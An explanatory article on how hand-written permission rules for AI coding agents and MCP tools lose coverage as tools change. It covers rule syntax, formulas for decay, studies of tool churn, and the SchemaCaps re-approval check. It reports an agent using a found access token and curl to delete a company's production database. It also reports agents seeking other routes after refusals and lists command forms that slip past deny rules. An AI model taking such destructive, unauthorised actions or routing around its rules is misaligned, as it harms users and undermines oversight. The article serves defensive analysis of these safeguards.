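# How hand-written safety rules for AI agents lose coverage as tools change

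## What hand-written rules for AI agents check

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing tool calls and reading the results. The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it performs each action and returns the result. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, therefore uses "agent" to mean the model and the software together. An agent asked to repair a failing test may make six tool calls to list the project's files, open two of them, change a line, run the tests and save the result.

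Many tool calls are shell commands. A shell is a program that reads a line such as `rm notes.txt`, starts the program named by the first word (`rm` deletes files) and passes it the remaining words as arguments. Programs that work this way are called command-line programs. Examples are `git`, which keeps a project's history and sends it to a shared server with `git push`, and `python`, which runs programs written in Python. Other tool calls go to an API, the set of requests that a service accepts from other software, such as "send this email". Cloud services, which rent out computers, storage and databases, have APIs and usually command-line programs too, so a one-line command on a laptop can delete a company's database.

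Agents also reach tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The server answers a `tools/list` request with each tool's name, description and input schema, which defines in machine-readable form the arguments the tool accepts. A `tools/call` request runs a tool. Agents can use `tools/list` to discover tools in the middle of a task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that no central authority verifies that names and descriptions fully describe what the tools do.

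A wrong tool call can destroy data or publish a password, so many agent products check the calls a model proposes before running them. The oldest and simplest check is a rule, which is a hand-written pattern matched against the text or arguments of a call, with a verdict of allow, deny or ask. "Ask" means the software waits for a person to answer. A denylist is a set of rules naming calls to block, an allowlist is a set naming calls to let through without asking, and an unmatched call is one that no rule names.

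### One command on its way through the rules

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads its rules from a settings file. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives the format as `Tool` or `Tool(specifier)`. `Bash` is the name of the shell tool, and an asterisk stands for any text. A small rule set might look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)", "Bash(rm -rf *)"],
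    "ask":   ["Bash(git clean *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Bash(git commit *)", "Bash(python *)"]
  }
}
```

Suppose the model proposes `git commit -m "Fix login" && git push origin main`, which saves a change and then publishes it. Claude Code first splits the line at `&&` into two commands, then checks them against the deny rules. The second command matches `Bash(git push *)`, so Claude Code refuses the whole line, even though an allow rule covers the first command. If the second command were `git clean -f`, which deletes files that git does not track, it would match the ask rule but no deny rule, and Claude Code would prompt the user. If it were `npm run test`, both commands would match allow rules and the line would run without a prompt.

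Deny rules always take precedence over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, regardless of which rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `aws *` blocks every command of Amazon's cloud program, including the harmless `aws s3 ls`, even if an allow rule permits that command.

Suppose the second command is `make docs`. No rule names it, so a default applies. In Claude Code, the default depends on the permission mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists several. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user. In `dontAsk` mode, which is meant for unattended scripts, it refuses anything not approved in advance. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it runs the command. In auto mode, now the starting mode on most individual and team plans, it sends the command to a second model for review. Deny rules apply in all of these modes, and a built-in set of read-only commands,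 such as `ls` and `cat`, normally runs without a prompt even without a rule.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works on a slightly different object. It treats a command as a list of arguments and compares the start of that list with a prefix. A rule against publishing, in the syntax of OpenAI's *Rules*, would read:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
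    not_match = ["git -C . push"],
)
```

The possible decisions are `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`, and when several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. The last two fields hold examples that Codex checks when it loads the file, so an author who has misjudged a pattern finds out early. The `not_match` line here records a real gap. `git -C . push` publishes the same work, but the prefix doesn't match it because its second argument is `-C`.

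Codex rules govern only commands that run outside its sandbox, a boundary the operating system enforces around files and network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an agent on the usual settings can edit files and run commands in its workspace without a prompt, but needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. The sandbox is therefore the first check on a command that no rule matches, and a person or a reviewing model is the second.

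Like Claude Code, Codex splits compound lines into separate commands, but only if the lines are simple. If a script contains a variable, a wildcard or a redirection, Codex treats the whole script as one call to the shell program `bash`. This makes allow rules safer, because a rule for `git add` can't then approve the commands that follow it. But it weakens `forbidden` rules. A rule against `git push` no longer matches `git push origin $BRANCH` inside such a script, because the call Codex checks begins with `bash`. The sandbox and the approval setting are then the only remaining safeguards.

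### What the text of a call leaves out

Both products judge the words of a command before it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `clean` does depends on a file in the project, the Makefile. In one workspace it deletes the `build` folder, which the next step recreates; in the other it deletes the source code and the project's whole history. Because the command is identical in both workspaces, a rule that judges only the words must give the same verdict in both, and one of them will be wrong.

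A rule can also miss a command because the same effect can be written in many ways. Anthropic warns in its documentation that `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub, fails to match if an option precedes the address, if the address begins with `https`, or if the address is in a variable. Anthropic also says that a deny rule on a shell command covers the form that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a rule that denies reading a password file covers Claude Code's own file tools and familiar commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

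Rules for MCP tools often have less text to check. A Claude Code rule can name a server or one of its tools, as in `mcp__github__get_*`, but the program skips any MCP rule in a settings file that also constrains an argument. It accepts deny rules of that kind only as a launch option. Codex also checks labels and always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, which helps to the extent that the tool's developer labelled it honestly.

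Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers write plain-English instructions that Claude Code's model reads but may not follow. Between 4% and 16% of the security instructions in these files had a matching built-in control that would enforce them without extra code, depending mostly on how closely the control had to fit. "Do not run rails credentials" has a matching control, because a deny rule can name that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, because permission patterns can't check the content of a commit. An instruction to run `npm publish` only when cutting a release also has none, because a pattern can specify the command but not the circumstances in which it is allowed.

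The estimate covers one product and only the instructions that a keyword search could find, about two thirds of those in the files. Teams may enforce some of the rest with their own scripts. Even so, the low figure suggests that a rule file contains only the part of a safety policy that can be written as a command or a path.

### Coverage and the two kinds of error

The coverage of a safeguard is the share of harmful tool calls, weighted by how often they occur, that it stops. If harmful call *i* occurs with frequency *wᵢ*, and *sᵢ* is 1 when the safeguard stops it and 0 when it does not, then

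coverage = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful calls that the rules let through, or one minus coverage. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls that they block. An example with ten invented calls and the Claude Code rule set above illustrates both rates. In it, the user has asked for a tidier project and wants nothing to leave the machine.

| Tool call | Effect | Harmful? | Rule that decides |
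|---|---|---|---|
| `git push origin main` | Publishes unfinished work | Yes | deny |
| `rm -rf src` | Deletes the source code | Yes | deny |
| `git -C . push` | Publishes unfinished work | Yes | none |
| `bash -c 'rm -rf src'` | Deletes the source code | Yes | none |
| `python tidy.py` | Deletes a database | Yes | allow |
| `npm run test` | Runs the tests | No | allow |
| `git commit -m "Fix typo"` | Saves a change locally | No | allow |
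| `python report.py` | Prints some totals | No | allow |
| `rm -rf build` | Deletes files that the next build recreates | No | deny |
| `make docs` | Builds the documentation | No | none |

If unmatched calls run, the rules stop two of the five harmful calls. With equal weights, coverage is 40% and the false-negative rate is 60%. The rules also block one harmless call in five, `rm -rf build`, for a false-positive rate of 20%. Refusing unmatched calls instead raises coverage to 80% and the false-positive rate to 40%. This difference comes entirely from the default, which also matters when the tools in use change. `python tidy.py` runs under either default because the allow rule for `python` covers every script.

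Equal weights are unrealistic. If the plain `git push origin main` made up sixteen of every twenty harmful calls and each of the other four made up one, coverage with the permissive default would be 85%. Short denylists can catch a fair share of harmful calls because agents tend to write commands in the common form. But the 85% depends on that mix of calls as much as on the rules.

An ask verdict is harder to score, since it stops a harmful call only if the person refuses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which probably made them less careful than they would be in their own work. Still, counting every prompt as a stopped call would greatly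 overstate how many harmful calls a rule set stops.

### Why people write rules anyway

Rules are fast and take little compute, because a line of text can be compared with a few dozen patterns without calling a model. Model-based review uses extra computation for each action it judges. Rules are also readable, and a team can keep the file alongside its code, debate a line and see who changed it. Codex has a command that prints which rules match a given example and the verdict.

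Security engineers most value getting the same verdict each time for the same call. Twelve of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed enforce their policies deterministically, with fixed code or by asking the user. A reviewing model may give a different verdict on a second run, and an attacker may be able to persuade it to change its verdict. Deterministic enforcement, however, requires somebody to specify the policy exactly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI describe the opposite trade-off in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), writing that their model-based reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

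Most individual users probably add rules just to stop the permission prompts. When Claude Code requests permission to run `npm test`, the user can answer "yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule allowing every command that begins with `npm test`.

### What users' own rule files contain

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Most of those prompts are no doubt for routine commands, so the high rate does not by itself show a problem. The comparison with plans is more telling, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

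As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had at least one allow rule for the shell in their settings files. Five percent of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for whole interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)` or `Bash(node:*)`, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because an interpreter will run whatever program it receives. That leaves only 1% or 2% of users whose shell allow rules were all narrower. The share of users with shell allow rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

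Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with a reviewing model, so it had reason to choose numbers that made the old system look bad. But they are counts from real settings files, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. They may already be out of date, because auto mode, the default on many plans since August, disregards allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code. It also shows users fewer prompts, so they have less reason to write rules to avoid them.

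Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit within OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed all commands beginning with `python`, though they give no percentage. They also found a configuration that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second agent with no sandbox and no approvals.

People without a software background make different mistakes. In Yan's experiment with 113 of them, those who could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed the decision, and they then mostly said yes. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the user's request and were carried out under these rules, a person had approved 133.

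Some experts knowingly choose the broad rule. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a 2026 set of lecture slides from UT Austin, reproduces the instructor's own settings. The allowlist contains bare `Bash`, which approves every shell command, and about twenty deny rules block well-known destructive actions such as `rm -rf /` or formatting a disk. The instructor defends these settings by saying that everything of value is already committed and pushed to a server, but tells students not to copy them because the deny list "cannot block what it does not match".

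## How a change in tools opens a gap in the rules

People write rules for the tools they know about. Coverage decay is the loss of coverage that occurs when the tools in use change and the rules stay the same. It can start when an agent begins using a tool that no rule names, when the arguments or defaults of a named tool change, or when work moves from a named command to a general one, such as a web request that can reach any service.

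### New tools

Suppose a team has deny rules for destructive `git`, `rm` and `aws` commands, then starts hosting one project with a second cloud provider. A developer installs that provider's command-line program. The rule file has no mistakes and still covers everything it did before, but none of its rules match the new program's delete commands, so the default for unmatched calls applies to them.

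Tools from MCP servers can arrive with less notice. If a server's operator adds a tool overnight, an agent can use it the next morning even though no one on the team installed anything.

A rule that matches tool names by pattern also covers matching tools that don't exist yet. Anthropic gives `mcp__puppeteer__*` as an allow rule for every tool on a server named puppeteer. The same rule allows any tool the server gains later, including a destructive one, without a prompt. A deny rule for `mcp__*` blocks every current and future MCP tool on every server, but the agent then has to work without MCP.

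### Known tools that change

GitHub runs a widely used MCP server. In October 2025 it merged several of the server's tools for reading pull requests (proposed changes to a project), including `get_pull_request` and `get_pull_request_files`, into a single tool, `pull_request_read`, whose `method` argument selects the operation (GitHub, 2025). Later that month it merged the separate tools for creating, submitting and deleting reviews into `pull_request_review_write` in the same way (GitHub, 2025).

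After the merger, a team's deny rule for the old delete tool matches nothing, because deletion is now one value of the `method` argument on a tool that also does harmless work. Since a Claude Code settings file can't hold a rule on an MCP argument, the team must deny the whole tool, let deletions through, or pass a narrower rule every time it starts Claude Code. The team may not even learn that it has to choose. Claude Code warns at startup about deny and ask rules that name an unknown tool, but the check skips any name containing an underscore, and every MCP tool name contains several.

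Allow rules can fail in the opposite way, by no longer matching harmless actions. One of Anthropic's examples, `mcp__github__get_*`, would have approved `get_pull_request`, but it does not match `pull_request_read`, so the default now applies to reading a pull request.

Developers have a good reason to keep merging tools, since every tool description takes up room in the model's input. When GitHub (2026) replaced its project-management tools with three general ones in January, it reported saving about 23,000 tokens, or half. But a name like `projects_write` contains less information for a rule to use than the names of the separate tools did.

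A changed default is harder to notice because the text of the call stays the same. For example, a `deploy` tool might publish to a test site when the caller names no target, until a new version makes the live site the default. The same call would then be harmful. A rule that denies the target `production` wouldn't block it, because in Claude Code a parameter rule never matches an argument that the model leaves out.

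### Work that moves to a general command

A cloud service will often accept the same request from its own command-line program, an MCP server, or a general web-request tool such as `curl`. A rule that denies only the command-line program leaves the other two routes open. Anthropic notes that limiting Claude Code's web-fetching tool to certain sites does not restrict network access, because an agent with shell access can still use `curl` to reach any URL.

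Work can move this way without any new tool, and a rule can itself cause it to move. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, observes that agents by design look for another path after a refusal. It also reports that some participants' agents did more than they were asked while staying inside the allowed workspace.

### The PocketOS deletion

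PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental firms. In late April 2026 the company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used `curl` to send Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held the live database and, as far as Crane could tell, all of its backups.

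Sources disagree about the date of the deletion. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives Friday, 25 April, but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. Crane says it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes it 24 April.

The public accounts do not show which rules were active. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted an instruction against destructive `git` commands, which doesn't mention cloud storage. Crane describes that instruction as part of the system prompt and project rules, which are only advisory. A model's explanation after the fact is also weak evidence of why it acted. Crane does not give Cursor's approval settings. According to a reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about a different deletion, the agent runs a destructive command without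 confirmation if Auto-Run is on or the command is on the allowlist. No published account shows whether either was true at PocketOS, or whether somebody approved a prompt. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that it had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Nobody has shown that a rule ever covered volume deletion, so the incident is not a demonstrated case of decay. It does show why it is hard to write rules for general commands. A deny rule on Railway's command-line program would not have matched a `curl` request, and a deny rule on `curl` would also have blocked many harmless downloads. The API was also the more dangerous route. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler (2026) for *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had called a legacy endpoint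 that lacked the delayed deletion already in the dashboard and command-line program.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token had account-wide access, the broadest of four levels, and concedes that Railway's interface did not make the right choice obvious. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the data. The recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

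Railway then changed the API. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that volume deletions through the API are now reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays the deletion of backups and is reconsidering how users choose a token's scope. A request with the same text now does much less damage. This change in the default happens to favour the user, and it took effect without anyone editing a rule file.

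### How fast coverage falls

Adding up harmful calls tool by tool gives coverage in a form that shows the effect of a change:

coverage = Σ *qₖrₖ*

Here *qₖ* is the share of all harmful calls that go through tool *k*, and *rₖ* is the rules' recall on that tool, the share of those calls that the rules stop. In a made-up example, 60% of harmful calls use file commands, where recall is 95%, and 40% use `git`, where recall is 82.5%, so coverage is 90%. A new tool then takes a tenth of the harmful calls, drawn evenly from the other two. A denylist that lets unmatched calls run has zero recall on the new tool, so coverage falls to 81%, even though recall on the old tools is unchanged.

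If the same thing happens every month, the losses compound. Let *c₀* be the starting coverage and *d* the share of harmful calls on listed tools that moves to unlisted tools each month. After *t* months,

coverage = *c₀*(1 − *d*)ᵗ.

If coverage starts at *c₀* = 90% and shrinks by *d* = 3% each month, both invented figures, it is 0.90 × 0.97¹² ≈ 62% after a year. The false-negative rate rises from 10% to 38%, so nearly four times as many harmful calls get through for the same number attempted. The loss is easy to overlook because coverage never falls by more than 2.7 percentage points in a month.

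Suppose instead that somebody keeps updating the rules but is always two months behind the tools. Only the movement of the last two months is then uncovered, and coverage holds at 0.90 × 0.97² ≈ 85% for as long as the updates continue. This assumes that the new rules are as good as the old ones were. Other values of *d* give quite different pictures:

| Harmful calls moving each month (invented) | Coverage after a year without updates | Coverage with a constant two-month lag |
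|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 88% |
| 3% | 62% | 85% |
| 10% | 25% | 73% |

If *d* is 1%, a team could neglect its rules for a year and lose ten points of coverage, but at 10% even a two-month lag causes a large loss. Counts of new and changed tools are easier to collect than *d*, but they can't replace it, because adding a hundred tools that no agent uses doesn't change coverage.

### Where the formula is too simple

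A constant *d* is the least realistic assumption, since a single release can move many calls at once. If the year's movement (twelve times 3%, or 36%) came in one month, coverage would drop to about 58%. That is close to the 62% reached with a constant *d*, but the team would be exposed for most of the year if the drop came in January and for only a few weeks if it came in December. With a two-month lag, coverage would be 58% for two months and 90% for the other ten, which still averages about 85%.

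The formula also holds only if the calls that move are a representative sample of all harmful calls on listed tools. If agents look for another path when a rule stops them, the calls most likely to move are the ones the rules used to catch. If 3% of all harmful calls moved each month and all of them came from that group, coverage after a year would be 54%.

Other simplifications make the formula too pessimistic. An old rule may cover part of what a new tool does, or happen to match because the new tool's name resembles an old one. If the existing rules stop 20% of harmful calls on new tools, coverage after a year is 69%, and in the long run it falls towards 20% rather than zero. Calls can also move back to the old tools when a new one proves unpopular.

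The starting value of 90% may be too high. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) audited 1,709 public denylists for AI agents and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them did not fully block what they were meant to block, though an incomplete list can still have high coverage.

### Silent misses and extra prompts

How a change in tools shows up depends on the default for calls that match no rule. If a denylist lets those calls run, a harmful call on a new tool succeeds and leaves no trace in the permission system, so the team finds out when it notices the damage. An allowlist that requires approval for everything else triggers a prompt the first time the agent uses the new tool.

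AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers limit what all the accounts in an organization may do. It says denylists need less maintenance because nobody has to update them when AWS adds a service. They need no update because the new service is allowed by default. With an allowlist, according to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, a new service stays unavailable until an administrator adds it. AWS recommends combining an allowlist of approved services for the whole organization with a denylist of specific forbidden actions.

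An allowlist that asks the user to approve unlisted calls also loses coverage as tools change, but the first effect is more interruptions. If an agent makes 200 harmless calls a day and the allowlist covers 95% of them, the user sees 10 prompts a day. If 3% of the covered calls then move to unlisted tools each month, the user sees about 68 prompts a day after a year.

Under an ask default, the recall on a new tool is the rate at which people refuse its harmful calls. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, that rate was about 14%. In Yan's, people with standing rules refused 33% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them as prompts, while people who had to approve every action refused 60%. With the invented values of 90% and 3%, these refusal rates would give coverage after a year of about 67%, 73% and 81% respectively, compared with 62% if unmatched calls run without a prompt. The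 figures are rough, partly because some of Yan's out-of-scope actions were mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, and partly because people with standing rules saw only the actions that their rules left for them to approve.

Yan also found that the people who refused more often saw more prompts, 18 against an average of 10.9, which complicates the idea that more prompts always mean more careless approval. But the sessions lasted about eleven minutes, hardly long enough for a habit to form. Evidence from longer use points the other way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, actions ran on automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would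 do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust.

Whoever maintains the rules also faces more pressure to fix those that block legitimate calls than those that miss harmful ones. A blocked developer has work to finish and will ask for a change the same day, but nobody complains about a harmful call that the rules would miss if no agent has made it yet. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes that tool developers write policies for their own tools, but warns that they have an incentive to choose the most permissive policy that lets the tool run smoothly. It therefore gives separate overseers a say and lets only the owner of a blocking policy relax it.

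An individual user with a settings file has no one overseeing their rules and can stop repeated permission prompts by adding one broad allow rule. If that rule allows every `python` command, it also approves requests that later scripts make to services the user didn't know about when saving the rule. That part of the allowlist then loses coverage without alerting the user, as a denylist does.

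## How often agent tools change

Researchers have so far counted the tools that change but have not measured *d*, the monthly share of harmful calls that moves to unlisted tools. Most of their data comes from MCP servers, because a server's response to `tools/list` is easy to save and compare with the next one.

### Releases of MCP servers

For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected the names of MCP servers from public directories and looked them up on npm, a JavaScript package site that keeps old releases. After removing servers that no longer ran, they had 515, with 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools. By a server's latest version, 54.6% of its original tools had been modified (32.5%) or dropped (22.1%). The average server also gained tools and arguments from one release to the next.

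The 54.6% covers changes of very different importance. On npm, the most common were edits to a tool's description and additions of new tools. Editing a description doesn't affect a rule that matches names and arguments, but a new tool can match no existing rule.

Liu and colleagues give no monthly rate, but a minimum can be calculated from the age of MCP. Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024, so no server in a July 2026 study can have a history longer than twenty months. If tools changed at a steady rate, at least 3.9% of them changed and at least 1.2% disappeared each month. Neither figure is an estimate of *d*, because when a tool disappears, its harmful calls may disappear too, or its work may move to a tool with another name, as happened when GitHub merged its pull-request tools.

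Every week for three months, the same team tested 1,869 servers hosted on Smithery, a platform for running MCP servers remotely. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The team blames compatibility problems caused by updates, but the error codes it recorded, mostly "bad request" and "internal server error", could have other causes. A broken server can't do damage, but an agent that still needs the job done will look for another tool.

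Agents also perform worse when their tools change. For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tools of 123 servers over five rounds, then scored twelve models on 201 tasks. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%, and planning and reasoning errors each rose by about a third. So tool changes may lead to more mistaken calls, as well as move them to places where the rules don't apply.

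### What the official registry records

MCP has an official public registry where client software looks up servers by name. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Kraishan compared each version with the next for the 8,900 servers that had more than one, making 37,160 comparisons.

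Just over half of these servers (51.1%) had changed their description, their installable package or their remote address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning every identifier stayed the same while the description or the destination changed. The remote address of 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same registry name, and MCP has no way to notify installed clients of such a move. Kraishan assumes that most of the 370 were routine migrations, but a client could not distinguish a migration from a takeover.

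Most of the silent changes are probably rewritten descriptions, since 36.4% of the servers had a description rewritten. The percentages exclude servers with a single version, which have had no chance to change. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers changed.

Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, apparently counted from the server's first publication. Many of these same-day changes may just be publishers correcting a new listing. Most users install a server later, so if the count does start at publication, the median does not support Kraishan's inference that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day.

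Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of being flagged for a serious weakness by an automated code scan. Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand and confirmed only 56% of them, and general carelessness in development may explain the link. Still, the result suggests that change is concentrated in servers that were already riskier.

The 72,606 registry records contain each server's description, packages and addresses, but not the names or input schemas of its tools. A server could add a destructive tool without any change to Kraishan's data. The 51.1% therefore includes many edits to wording that no rule depends on, and leaves out the tool changes that matter most.

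### Compatible updates that allow more

Developers usually consider an update backward compatible if every call that worked before still works. Such an update can still let an agent do more than the user approved. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) takes its main example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted two arguments, `command` and `timeout_ms`, and rejected anything else. Version 0.1.35 also accepts `shell`, which can be any string and selects the program that interprets the command.

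Suppose a team had written rules for `command` assuming that bash, a common shell, would interpret it. The rules deny `rm -rf` and any command that starts another shell. After the update, the agent can set `shell` to PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, and pass `Remove-Item -Recurse src`, which deletes the `src` folder. Nothing in `command` matches the rules. They still work on every old call but don't cover new calls like this one, which the update made possible.

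Set notation shows why compatibility is the wrong test. Let *A*(*S*) be the set of calls that input schema *S* accepts. An update from *S* to *S′* is compatible when

*A*(*S*) ⊆ *A*(*S′*),

so the set of accepted calls may only grow. To keep an approval safe, the comparison has to run the other way. Let *Vₐ*(*S*) be the values that argument *a* can take in an accepted call, counting "left out" as a value. The update gives the agent no new freedom over *a* when

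*Vₐ*(*S′*) ⊆ *Vₐ*(*S*).

Under the old schema, `shell` could only be left out, and the new one allows any string, so the update fails this test but passes the compatibility test. The full definition compares combinations of arguments because a schema can allow two values separately but forbid them together.

Some arguments matter much more than others. Ameur and colleagues call an argument authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how it runs. `shell` and `webhookUrl` (an address that receives data) are authority-bearing, but a limit on the number of search results is not.

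### A check that asks only when permissions grow

SchemaCaps is a program that sits between the agent's software and an MCP server and decides whether an old approval still holds. When a server publishes a new definition for an approved tool, the check runs as follows:

1. If the server's launch command or reported name has changed, suspend the tool.
2. If the client's own list of harmless arguments has grown to include one of the tool's existing arguments, suspend it.
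3. If the server has withdrawn the tool's read-only label, or newly labelled it as destructive or as reaching outside systems, suspend it.
4. If the input schema is unchanged, keep the approval and stop.
5. If the old schema ties arguments together, suspend the tool, because checking them one at a time would be unsafe. A schema that requires either `id` or `full_path` is an example.
6. Suspend the tool if it now accepts undeclared fields that it used to reject. Do the same if an argument outside the harmless list is new on an object that rejected unknown fields, has become optional, newly accepts an empty value, or has a different default. An argument that has disappeared also counts if it was required or had a default, since the server now chooses its value.
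7. For each argument outside the harmless list, test whether the old schema already accepted every value that the new one accepts. Suspend the tool unless the answer is a definite yes.
8. If nothing has triggered a suspension, keep the approval and record the new schema.

While a tool is suspended, the model can't see or call it. The user may approve the new version, tighten the policy or refuse. An update that only narrows an argument doesn't need the user's approval, even if it breaks old calls. The list of harmless arguments is empty by default, so the check covers every argument, and a server can't avoid it by giving a dangerous argument an innocent name.

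No program can carry out the comparison in step 7 for every possible schema. Ameur and colleagues therefore combine an existing schema checker with a random search for a value that the new schema accepts and the old one rejects. They tested the whole procedure on 600 artificial changes, of which 330 widened something. The version they first submitted for publication missed 27 of those. The corrected version missed none, but also flagged 123 of the 270 changes that widened nothing.

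### What each approval policy costs

The pilot study covers official reference servers and the most downloaded third-party servers on npm that run on the user's own machine. Ameur and colleagues sampled up to 20 releases per package from January 2025 to September 2026, installed each one and requested its list of tools. A total of 604 releases of 39 servers returned a list. Between successive releases, a tool's input schema changed in 1,197 cases, and 580 of these changes were backward compatible. Of those 580, 412 (71%) widened at least one argument or allowed undeclared fields.

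Most of the 412 changes would not worry a security engineer. Two authors independently labelled 176 arguments, and a third settled their disagreements. By the final labels, at least 76 compatible changes added or widened an authority-bearing argument. Two servers account for most of these. A mobile-automation server added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools, and an error-tracking server added a regional address to 15.

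The authors then counted how often each policy would have asked a user to approve a tool again:

| When the user must approve again | Requests for existing tools | Requests including new tools | Widening changes accepted silently, out of 412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old call would fail | 617 | 1,524 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps finds or suspects a widening | 645 | 1,552 | 0 |
| The input schema changes at all | 1,197 | 2,104 | 0 |
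| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | 2,911 | 0 |

SchemaCaps stops all 412 widenings and needs only 28 more requests than the compatibility policy. Pinning the input schema, which means asking about every change to it, takes nearly twice as many requests. Pinning the whole definition takes three times as many, including 807 for changes to only a title or description.

Even the SchemaCaps total is about one request per new release, not counting new tools. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that 645 requests in 21 months can still lead users to approve them automatically, and they did not test how users respond. People readily approved prompts in the experiments by Anthropic and Yan, so a prompt will often delay a widening only briefly.

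A client can ask less often by judging arguments by their names. The authors tried a short list of hand-written patterns that flag words typical of authority-bearing arguments, which cut the requests to 413. About a quarter of the flagged arguments were harmless, and the patterns found at most 60% of the authority-bearing ones, missing `saveScript` among others. Like other hand-written rules, the patterns can lose coverage as tools change.

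The 907 new tools in the second column average 1.6 per pair of successive releases, and an existing denylist would miss most of them. But the sample is not random, and the changes are spread unevenly across it. Third-party servers averaged nearly five schema changes per pair of releases, while official servers averaged about one for every four pairs.

Few products make this check. Ameur and colleagues looked at eight clients, developer kits and scanners in September 2026 and could determine how six of them behave. None of the six asks for approval again when a tool's schema widens. The code editor VS Code ties approvals to a tool's name, and they remain valid after the change.

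### The same call with a different effect

A server can also change what a tool does without changing its input schema. SchemaCaps then stops at step 4, and pinning the definition doesn't help either. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) ran identical calls against successive releases of real MCP servers and recorded the results.

The clearest example is GitHub's `create_repository` tool, which sets up a new project. A call that gives only a name makes the project public in version 1.3.0 but private in version 1.4.0. Similarly, one call to the server for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, creates a resource with public network access in release beta.31 but without it in beta.32.

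GitHub and Microsoft changed the tools' published definitions when they changed the defaults, so a client that compared definitions could have noticed. In two other cases, the tool's behavior changed but the relevant definition stayed the same. An older release of the reference server for `git` wrongly treats a certain argument as a command option and writes a file, while a newer release rejects the call. One release of DBHub, a server for databases, fails to enforce its read-only mode, and a later release fixes this.

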